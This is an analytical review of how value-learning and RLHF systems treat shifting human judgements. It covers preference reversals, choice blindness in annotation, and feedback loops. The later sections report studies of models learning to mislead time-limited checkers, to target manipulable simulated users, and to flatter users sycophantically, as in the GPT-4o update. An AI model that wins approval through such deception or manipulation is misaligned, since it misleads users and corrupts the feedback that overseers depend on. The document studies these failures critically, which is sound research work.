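# Which human judgements should a value-learning system treat as its target when feedback shapes preferences?

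## From a rater's judgement to the target a system learns

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to get a system to infer what it should pursue from human judgements, choices or behaviour. It exists because goals are hard to write down by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that takes the robot's sensor readings and gives a high score when the egg is good, but most people can tell by looking at the egg. A value learner tries to make use of their judgement.

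A value learner's target is the set of judgements it is supposed to get right, whether someone has made them or only would make them under some condition. Asking a person for a judgement can change it, as can months of reading what the system writes, so the system can't always just find a judgement she already holds. The candidate targets then include what she thought before, what she thinks now, what she would think after reflection, and what somebody else thinks. When these conflict, the system can't satisfy them all.

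### Comparing, scoring, training

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) arguably the most common approach to aligning AI systems, meaning getting them to do what people intend. Companies also use other methods to train modern language models. For a maths problem or a piece of code, a developer can reward the system when the answer checks out. When there is no answer to check, developers ask people which response they prefer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, for example, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better.

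A rater is anyone whose judgement is used in training. Some raters are paid annotators who work through a queue, and others are ordinary users. Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows one screen where ChatGPT users choose between two answers side by side, and another with only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

The process starts when a rater sees a prompt and two answers, A and B, and marks the better one. In the 2017 experiments, contractors instead compared video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They typically took three to five seconds per pair. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers excluded pairs that the contractors couldn't compare.

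Next, engineers fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. They adjust it until its numbers predict which answers the raters picked. Then they train the system itself. The system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is needed because reinforcement learning requires far more verdicts than any person could supply. Christiano and colleagues used human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. For most of the training, no human is looking, and the system learns from a prediction of what the rater would have said.

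OpenAI's InstructGPT project brought the method to general-purpose language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts on some 33,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 on this data. Their labellers preferred the new model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred the new models at about the same rate, so the improvement didn't simply reflect the quirks of the people whose ratings were used in training.

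Two details in that work matter when raters' judgements change. First, the comparing and training steps can repeat. Raters compare answers from the improved system, engineers fit a new reward model, and the system trains again. The raters are then judging text that their earlier choices helped to produce. (InstructGPT did this only to a limited extent, since most of the comparisons used answers from models that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning.) Second, the researchers claimed only that the procedure aligns the model with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with human values in general.

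### The formula that turns choices into scores

A rater's click says "A" or "B". A reward model needs a number. To get from one to the other, engineers need some theory of how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, r(B) is the score of answer B, and P is the chance that the rater picks A. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If A is one point ahead, P is about 73%, and if A is two points ahead, P is about 88%. Elo ratings in chess turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

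Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the formula above from a simpler one. The simpler formula assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i/(p_i+p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, then dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator, gives the formula above. Fitting the reward model then means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on differences in reward.

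Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves them unchanged. If a rater came to enjoy everything she read more by the same small amount, her comparisons would not reveal it.

The formula allows for erratic choices, since even a clearly better answer sometimes loses. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, however much better one option is, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Both assumptions treat inconsistency as noise around a fixed r, which is questionable.

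People who use the formula usually assume that r exists before anyone asks the question. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this assumption formally, as the existence of a reward function that, when put into the formula, gives the rater's choice probabilities for every prompt and every pair of answers. Tomašev and colleagues describe the aim of RLHF as shrinking the gap between people's true preferences and the learned model of them, which makes sense only if people have true preferences.

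A successful fit doesn't establish that. The fitting procedure returns scores for whatever choices it receives. If those scores go on to predict new choices well, then the rater's choices are regular. But a preference that she put together on the spot could be perfectly regular too, if the same kind of question kept prompting her to put it together in the same way. (Psychologists have a good deal of evidence that people do construct preferences like this.)

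The usual use also assumes that r stays fixed while the raters work. Most RLHF pipelines train one reward model on comparisons pooled from all raters, and as *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) points out, this implicitly treats preferences as stable over time and alike across people. Lambert doubts that preferences are stable even within one sitting. A rater's preferences can shift over a long run of examples, but the model treats each example as independent of the earlier ones.

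Researchers know about several of these failures. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Raters also differ in their tastes, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result that pairwise choices alone can't recover the mix of tastes in a group. For that, raters have to rank three or more answers at once. The same problem presumably arises when a single rater's taste changes halfway through and nobody records the dates, because in the pooled data she looks just like two people who disagree.

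Some methods drop the assumption of a fixed r. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) models a user whose hidden preferences switch a limited number of times. An agent that gets no feedback after it acts can keep serving the old preferences for a constant fraction of the time. With that feedback, it makes roughly one mistake per switch, as long as the situation is otherwise clear. This is progress in tracking people's changing preferences, but it leaves open whether the agent caused the switch and whether it was right to follow it.

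### An answer, a preference, a sensibility

Suppose a company hires a rater, Ruth, to review a language model's prose for six months. She reads pairs of passages and picks the better one in each pair. In January she nearly always picks the plainer passage, but by the end of June she usually picks the ornate one.

Perhaps only Ruth's answers changed. The company might have sent round new guidelines that praise "vivid" writing. Or she may be tired and have noticed that nobody queries her work when she picks the fancier passage. In either case, she would still rather read the plain one if left alone with the two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that people label preferences under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, and that a labeller may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Lambert cites a related argument from economics,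 made by Amartya Sen in 1973, that what a person chooses and what she prefers are different things.

Perhaps Ruth's preference changed, and she would now rather read the ornate passage even with no guidelines and nobody watching. The change could still be narrow. She might like decoration in the short stories she rates for work but still want her newspaper plain.

Or the change reached her sensibility, which is her lasting disposition to notice, feel and appraise, and the source of her particular judgements. She now hears the rhythm of sentences she would have skimmed in January, and plain writing has started to seem thin to her. She picks different novels and writes longer letters, though the company never asked her to rate either. A change like this carries over to texts she hasn't seen yet and would probably outlast the job.

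A rater's preferences can also change while her answers stay the same. Ruth might come to love ornate prose between January and June but keep choosing the plain passages, because she is conscientious and her instructions tell her to.

We can't tell these explanations apart from the comparisons alone. Ruth could make the same clicks whether she was following new guidelines or had developed a new sensibility, and identical clicks give identical scores. Pooling her comparisons can also misrepresent her. If she favoured plain passages in half of them and ornate ones just as strongly in the other half, the fitted scores for plain and ornate would come out about equal, as they would for a rater with no preference, even though Ruth had a clear preference in each half.

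The right fix depends on which explanation is true. If only Ruth's answers changed, the company can rewrite the guidelines and ask again to get her real preference. If her preference or her sensibility changed, rewording the question won't recover her January judgement, because she no longer holds it. A preference that existed before anyone asked for feedback, like Ruth's in the first case, is a revealed preference. (Economists use the term for preferences inferred from choices.) A shaped preference is one that the request for feedback, or the system itself, helped to produce or alter.

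*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest thing to these levels in the technical literature. It replaces the single fixed reward function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" a person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. This can represent a Ruth whose evaluations change, but it puts her preference and her sensibility into one symbol, so it can't by itself distinguish a local change of taste from a change in the kind of reader she is.

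### Influence, legitimacy, authority

Three questions about Ruth are easy to run together. Did the system influence her? Was the influence legitimate? And whose judgement settles that?

Whether a system influenced a person is a factual question only once a baseline for comparison has been specified. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if her evaluations develop differently from how they would have developed had the system done nothing. People's tastes change even without the system. If Ruth joined a book club in February and would have come to love ornate prose regardless, then by this standard the system didn't influence her, however much of its prose she read. The baseline also removes both the model's prose and the daily task of judging prose, so the comparison can't separate their effects. And Ruth lives through those six months only once, so nobody can observe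 how her evaluations would have developed without the system.

A change of values is legitimate if it came about in a way that leaves the new values with authority, and we can't tell much about that from its size. A good writing course might change Ruth exactly as the job did, and people pay for writing courses. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand he never wants to see conspiracy material, and afterwards he always wants to see it. Most readers will feel that the later Bob's approval shouldn't count. Yet the researchers can keep the mathematics the same, change the story, and get a case where the influence looks desirable, so the mathematics alone can't settle whether a change is legitimate. An absence of influence doesn't guarantee a good result either, since people left alone can also develop badly.

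The remaining question is who decides whether Ruth's change in taste was legitimate. By her January standards, the job might have spoiled her taste, but in June she might say that she has finally learned to read. Siding with her June view because she knows more by then assumes that the job educated her, which is the point in dispute, while siding with her January view gives a person's earlier self a veto over everything she later learns. The company and the model's users have views too. Even if they all agreed that her change was legitimate, it wouldn't follow that the model should write ornate prose for everyone else.

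## How asking for a judgement changes it

Ruth's taste in prose had six months to change, but the way someone asks for a judgement can affect that judgement much faster, even without an AI system. Some of the clearest evidence comes from gambling experiments.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

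- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets pay almost the same on average. The safe bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot is worth 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in a series of pairs, picking the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. If a student's choices and prices both come from how much she values the bets, she should ask more for the bet she picked. But 127 of the 173 put the higher price on the long shot every time they had picked the safe bet.

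The researchers' explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. A seller hardly needs to adjust from $4 but has to come down by about three quarters from $16, and most people stop too soon. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning seems to count for more.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found that carelessness alone couldn't explain the students' answers. In 42.5% of cases the students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and in only 3.1% did they do the reverse. The test assumed that a student truly prefers the safe bet with the same probability, p, in both tasks, and allowed one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Fitting this to the results requires p(1−p) to be 0.295, which is impossible because p(1−p) is never more than 0.25. The students weren't indifferent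 either. They rated the strength of their preferences at about 3.1 out of 4 for the choices they later contradicted, much the same as for the ones they didn't.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 14 students who played for real money on a roulette wheel, after careful instructions and three rounds of choices and prices. Six reversed on every pair where they had picked the safe bet, and five more reversed on some of those pairs.

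Afterwards the researchers interviewed 11 of these students and tried to talk them out of it. In one transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic record a student who had picked the safe bet three times out of three, but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. The interviewer "sold" him the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and bought that back for 401. He now had neither bet and was down 149 points, and she could repeat the trades for as long as he stuck to his answers. He saw the problem immediately but still insisted that he'd be happier playing the safe bet. He thought cutting his price for the long shot to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational". Two of the 11 students refused to change anything.

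A value learner trained on this student's choices will give him the safe bet, while one trained on his prices will give him the long shot. Either could predict his future answers of the same kind very well. Companies that collect comparisons on one screen and ratings of single answers on another could find the same conflict in a single rater's judgements.

### Preferences put together on the spot

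*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the two decades of research that followed. Theories of rational choice assume what Slovic calls procedure invariance, meaning that the order of someone's preferences shouldn't depend on how you measure it. Weight meets this condition, since a stone that is heavier than another on a pan balance will also be heavier on a sliding scale. But the order of people's preferences often changes with the method, and Slovic concludes that people frequently construct their preferences while answering.

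One might suspect instead that people's preferences just go round in circles. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by adding a third option, a sum of cash that lay between a person's two prices. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $6, but takes $5 in cash when offered either the cash or the bet. Then she has overpriced the bet by her own lights. Only 10% of the reversals turned out to be circular preferences. The other 90% came from a gap between pricing and choosing, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. (This doesn't make the choice the "true" preference. The gap would look the same if the error lay in the choosing.)

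The effect also appears outside gambling. In one study that Slovic describes, people considered two road safety programmes. Programme X would cut annual casualties to 500 and cost $55 million a year, while programme Y would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. When researchers asked people to choose, 67% chose X. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing, and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Someone who wrote that X should cost $30 million implied that she preferred Y when X cost $55 million. Judged by these answers, only 4% favoured X. Saving more lives is an easy reason to give for choosing X, but filling in the missing figure forces people to weigh lives against money.

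A constructed preference is a shaped preference that someone forms when asked, from whatever considerations are on her mind. Slovic illustrates the idea with three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them".

He makes this claim only about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In 1979 the economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the gambling results, but the reversals persisted under their improved incentives and controls. Later economists eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which is evidence that people can become consistent. A rater who compares two poems gets no such feedback, because nothing happens afterwards to show her that she chose wrongly.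 The markets may simply have trained people to give matching answers, rather than uncovering a preference they already had.

If preferences are constructed, then a value learner can't treat every effect of the question as a distortion. Suppose Ruth had no view about two particular passages until the company asked. Then there was no earlier preference for the screen to distort. We also can't compare her answer with the one she would have given if nobody had asked, because she wouldn't have given one. We can only compare one way of asking with another. In an earlier paper that Slovic quotes, he and his colleagues argued that people who design surveys to put a price on environmental improvements should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". The designers of a value-learning system likewise have to justify how they ask, and pointing to people's answers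 is a weak justification when a different screen would have produced different answers.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

People also misremember or misdescribe choices they made seconds ago. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

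Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. They missed swaps between quite different faces as often as swaps between similar ones. Their explanations for choices they had not made were as long, detailed and confident as those for real choices, and some mentioned features absent from the face they had chosen. The researchers call this choice blindness.

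Some of the explanations, though, fitted only the original face. One participant praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. So part of the original judgement could survive even when the participant raised no objection. Some participants may have noticed the swap but been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews afterwards ruled this out, but he was relying on self-reports, which the experiment gives us some reason to be wary of.

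*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) showed that the trick also works outside the laboratory, by swapping shoppers' favourite jams and teas. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the experimenters exchanged cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

This does not yet show that anyone's preference changed. A shopper might defend the grapefruit jam but still choose the cinnamon-apple. To find out, the experimenters have to ask shoppers again which jam they prefer.

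In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), experimenters led participants to believe they had chosen faces they had actually rejected. When participants saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to switch to the face they had originally rejected. They also rated those faces more highly than before. Because the experimenters decided which choices to swap, the results are easier to interpret than those of older experiments, in which people re-rated things after choosing freely between them.

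In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked participants during a close Swedish general election how they meant to vote, and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly altered the answers to put participants in the opposing camp, asked participants to explain the altered answers, added up the score, and asked again how they would vote. Participants detected no more than 22% of the alterations, and their voting intentions shifted.

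*Depolarizing American voters* (2020), which gave American voters false feedback about their survey answers, proposes that this happens because people treat their own answers as evidence about themselves. On this account, a voter who sees that she apparently gave a moderate answer looks for a reason why she would have, finds one, and concludes that she is fairly moderate. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report a result that fits this explanation and suggests that what people believe they chose matters even when the belief is false. People confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through what looked like the wrong action, and their later preferences changed too.

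But the effect on voting is not reliable. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in Argentina and saw no change in voting intentions (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Their participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, and some of their political judgements were very hard to manipulate. The Swedish and American studies also don't show that the effect lasts. The Swedish experimenters asked their second question as soon as they had tallied the survey, and the American researchers claim only that voters saw themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily". Such a shift is at most a change of preference, far short of a change in someone's sensibility.

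### Swapping the answers that annotators choose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied choice blindness in RLHF with three experiments. In the first, 50 paid participants recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public training dataset. After four of these choices, participants saw the answer they had rejected on the next page, labelled as their choice, and were asked to justify it. They could no longer see the two answers side by side.

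Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw in its place a garbled answer that described Lucifer as a planet, and praised the garbled answer as specific and accurate.

The content of the justifications makes the 91% look less dramatic. In 42 trials (21%) the participant's reasons matched the swapped answer. In 69 trials (34.5%) they matched the answer she had really chosen, although she raised no objection. Another 71 were too vague to match either, along the lines of "Good response. I like it". So in a third of the trials the original judgement seems to have been intact, and the clearest sign that anyone took on the new one appears in about a fifth. Even there, a participant may only have been describing the text in front of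 her. (Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks.)

The difference between noticing the swap silently and not noticing it matters a great deal for the question of whether asking changes a preference. Wu argues that this difference is immaterial for training, because annotation platforms record only clicks. But the participants clicked before the swap, so their clicks recorded what they actually chose.

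The sample is also small. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps, so all 18 objections came from the other 11. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of undetected swaps, but this is calculated as if the 200 trials were independent. A suspicious person is likely to object more than once, so the real uncertainty is wider. Nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, since Prolific workers needed a 95% approval rating to take part and had little to gain by complaining. I don't think any of this threatens the basic finding that most people let most swaps pass, which agrees well with the face experiment.

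Wu's experiment can't show how often ordinary annotators give bad labels, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers and annotators rarely have to defend each one in writing. Wu also didn't ask participants to choose a second time, so the experiment can't show whether a swap changed what they preferred. The claim that swaps change preferences rests on the earlier studies of faces and elections.

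### Language models as judges

If people are unreliable, companies could have language models compare answers instead. Wu's second experiment tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of answers. Each model picked an answer and gave its reasons. The experimenter then thanked it for picking the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with the switch in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%.

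The models did better than the humans, but they could see their earlier reasoning. When Wu had them answer only "A" or "B" at the start, four models accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. This is the surge to "over 50%" in Wu's abstract, but it wasn't typical, since six models still detected almost every false attribution.

Open disagreement swayed models much more often than misattribution did. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but told it that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider, models typically gave way, at a median rate of 91.4% across thirteen models. A coding error spoiled this condition for the other two. These are mostly small or older models, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer ones. But replacing the human rater with a model doesn't guarantee a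 judgement that is independent of how someone asks for it.

### What bad labels do to a reward model

In the third experiment, which did not involve choice blindness, Wu measured how much damage wrong labels do. Wu took about 160,000 human comparisons, flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, and trained two kinds of reward model on them, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The main measure was how much higher, on average, the reward model scored the answer people preferred than the other answer. Halving this gap took 16.3% flipped labels in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one.

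Meanwhile, the usual measure, the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, barely changed. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If the better answer in a pair leads by two points, raters pick it about 88% of the time. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduces that to 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 73%, which corresponds to a lead of one point. The lead has halved, but the better answer is still ahead, so the pair still counts as correctly ordered. With unlimited data, random flips would shrink every lead but preserve the order until half the labels were wrong. Real data is limited, so noise also changes some of the order. With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model disagreed with an uncorrupted one on about 11% of test pairs.

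To test whether this affects the answers users would get, Wu used Best-of-N. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, here up to 64, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. An uncorrupted reward model then scored the chosen answers. With clean labels, choosing this way raised that score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50%.

The zero is unsurprising, because flipping half the labels at random is the same as deciding them all by coin toss, which leaves nothing to learn. The more worrying result is that every reward model, even the one trained on coin tosses, gave its own picks higher scores as N grew. This happens because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of four, whatever the numbers mean. A developer who watched only those scores would think the system was improving.

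Wu also points out that constructed preferences aren't random noise, because wording and layout can push many raters the same way. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest leads nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest leads left it largely intact. If raters are most suggestible on close calls, the damage could be much worse than random flipping implies. That's a reasonable guess, but Wu's evidence for it comes from the language models, and in the face experiment people did no better with dissimilar pairs.

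Wu's participants agreed with the labels already in the data only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance. This suggests that many real labels may be unstable, but two people can also disagree because they have firm preferences that differ. Measuring instability would require giving the same person the same pair twice, which Wu leaves for future work. Without that test, we can't say whether the share of unstable labels in ordinary annotation is close to 16%, let alone 33%.

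### Where stable preferences are likely

The opposite view is that most comparisons are unlike these experiments. The gambling researchers deliberately built pairs with nearly equal payoffs. People would presumably choose $400 over $4 however the question was put. Similarly, a rater comparing a working recipe with one that leaves out the flour doesn't need to construct much of a preference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticise annotation data in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but they think it is reasonable to treat raters' choices as genuine preferences when the raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views persist over time, and the interface doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions. The InstructGPT results support this view, because labellers who had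 supplied no training data also preferred the new models, which would be hard to explain if raters' choices were mostly momentary whims.

The critics expect problems with judgements of political neutrality, harmfulness, appropriateness, emotional support and controversial advice. A rater may have no view at all on some of these. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question asked months apart were only weakly related. They think such people were answering to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

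A constructed preference can be worth learning from. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues would call this a weak preference and train on it, provided that her choices vary because different legitimate considerations come to mind. If her choices vary with the order in which A and B appear on the screen, the reward model is learning an effect of the display. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeating and rewording the question, so a single click per pair isn't enough.

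I find the opposite view convincing for answers that differ plainly in quality, but those are the comparisons where it matters least whom a company asks, or how. Value learning is harder when competent answers differ in tone, emphasis or values. Such cases presumably become more common as systems improve and stop making obvious mistakes like leaving out the flour. Ruth's job was like this if both passages were well written and one was merely plainer. In that case, the question may have shaped her January answers as much as her June ones, so the company can't assume that going back to the January answers would recover what she really thought.

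## How systems trained on feedback change the people who give it

The wording of a question can change a rater's answer, but it stays the same whatever she answers. A system that developers retrain on each round of feedback changes in response to raters. If some of the answers they approve of also change them, the next round of ratings will differ from the last.

Suppose Ruth's company retrains its model every month on her choices. In January she slightly favours passages that contain a striking image. The reward model learns this preference, the February model writes more striking images, and Ruth reads them all month. By March a passage without one seems flat to her, so her choices push the model further in the same direction. In this approval loop, developers train a system to win approval, training finds outputs that raise it, some of those outputs change the rater's preferences, and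 the next version is trained on her changed ratings.

The system doesn't need to have any plans for Ruth. A passage can change how she judges that very passage, say by opening with a compliment to readers of taste. Training rewards this directly, because the higher rating goes to the passage that earned it. Months of reading can also shift her taste more generally, but no single passage gets the credit for that, since engineers usually hold the reward model fixed while the system trains. The shift gets in through the next batch of ratings instead. (Carroll and colleagues show formally that training can also reward a system for changing the person who judges it.)

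Researchers have mostly tested one link of this loop at a time, so a strong result about one link isn't proof of the whole loop.

### Misled about the facts, or changed in what she values

A system can raise its ratings by getting a rater to believe something false. Suppose a programmer approves some code because the model's explanation convinces her that it works. If you show her that the code crashes, she'll withdraw her approval. She always wanted code that runs, and she was wrong about whether she had it. If Ruth has come to love ornate prose, there is no similar mistake to show her. She could learn exactly how the company trained the model and still prefer the ornate passage.

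The remedies differ too. A company can help a misled programmer by giving her more time or running the code for her. Neither would change Ruth's taste, because she isn't making a factual mistake.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people check a model's answers under time limits. After RLHF, the answers convinced the checkers more often without being correct more often. The checkers ended up with false beliefs, but nothing suggests that they stopped wanting correct answers.

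Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only a small minority of those users rewarded manipulative answers, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with the rest. This is good evidence that training for approval can produce manipulation. But simulated users have no tastes or friendships for a model to change, so the experiment couldn't test what happens to people afterwards. Later researchers had real people interact with agreeable systems and measured those people's judgements. In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally ran a public test of how training on user feedback changes a model.

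### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users excessively. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

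OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within a week. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The later one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes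 favours agreeable answers.

This could happen without anybody giving a different rating. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, training favours the frank answer by 7.4 to 6.4. If the two signals count equally, training favours the flattering answer by 7 to 6.5.

OpenAI then reviewed the new model before launch. Its automated tests looked good, though none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the model, which it now calls the wrong decision.

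OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change, not just the use of thumbs data, "may have played a part", and neither account includes an experiment that removes the thumbs signal and keeps everything else. The episode is decent evidence that optimising for approval can produce sycophancy in a real product. It isn't evidence that the product changed anyone's values, because users may have liked agreement before, during and after the update.

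In its earlier account, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help if people enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. But if they get used to flattery and frank answers start to seem cold, their long-term satisfaction will reflect preferences that the flattery has changed. A company can't tell which has happened from the satisfaction scores, because in the second case the change itself would make them high.

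### Advice that takes the user's side

To find out whether sycophancy changes people, researchers have to measure their judgements as well as their approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both in two experiments on personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. An enlarged version, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

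They began by checking how sycophantic existing models were. Across 11 of them, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. The team also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they kept, the community's verdict was yes. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. (The human figure is zero only because the researchers selected the posts that way, so 51% shouldn't be read as the size of a gap on ordinary quarrels.)

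In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the other, more realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves, all on seven-point scales.

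People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels, at up to two points for being in the right and nearly one and a half for willingness to repair. Participants apologised or admitted fault in about 75% of the letters they wrote to the other person after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

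Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. A system trained on those quality ratings would therefore learn to give more of the replies that shifted people's judgements. When the researchers labelled identical replies as coming from an AI or from a person, participants trusted the "AI" replies less, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the replies swayed them.

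The one-point gap is hard to attribute to sycophancy, though, because the comparison chatbot told people that they had behaved unacceptably. The flattering chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, the critical one may have made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took would-be neutral replies as approval. There was also no group without a chatbot, so we don't know how far either chatbot moved people. The approval gap looks rather small given how different the two chatbots were. In the live chats, the one that condemned people's conduct scored only about half a point lower on quality than the one that defended it.

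A later study of 1,099 people compared a sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else isn't the same measure as thinking oneself in the right, so this doesn't contradict Cheng's result, but it suggests that some of the gap in Cheng's experiments came from the criticism.

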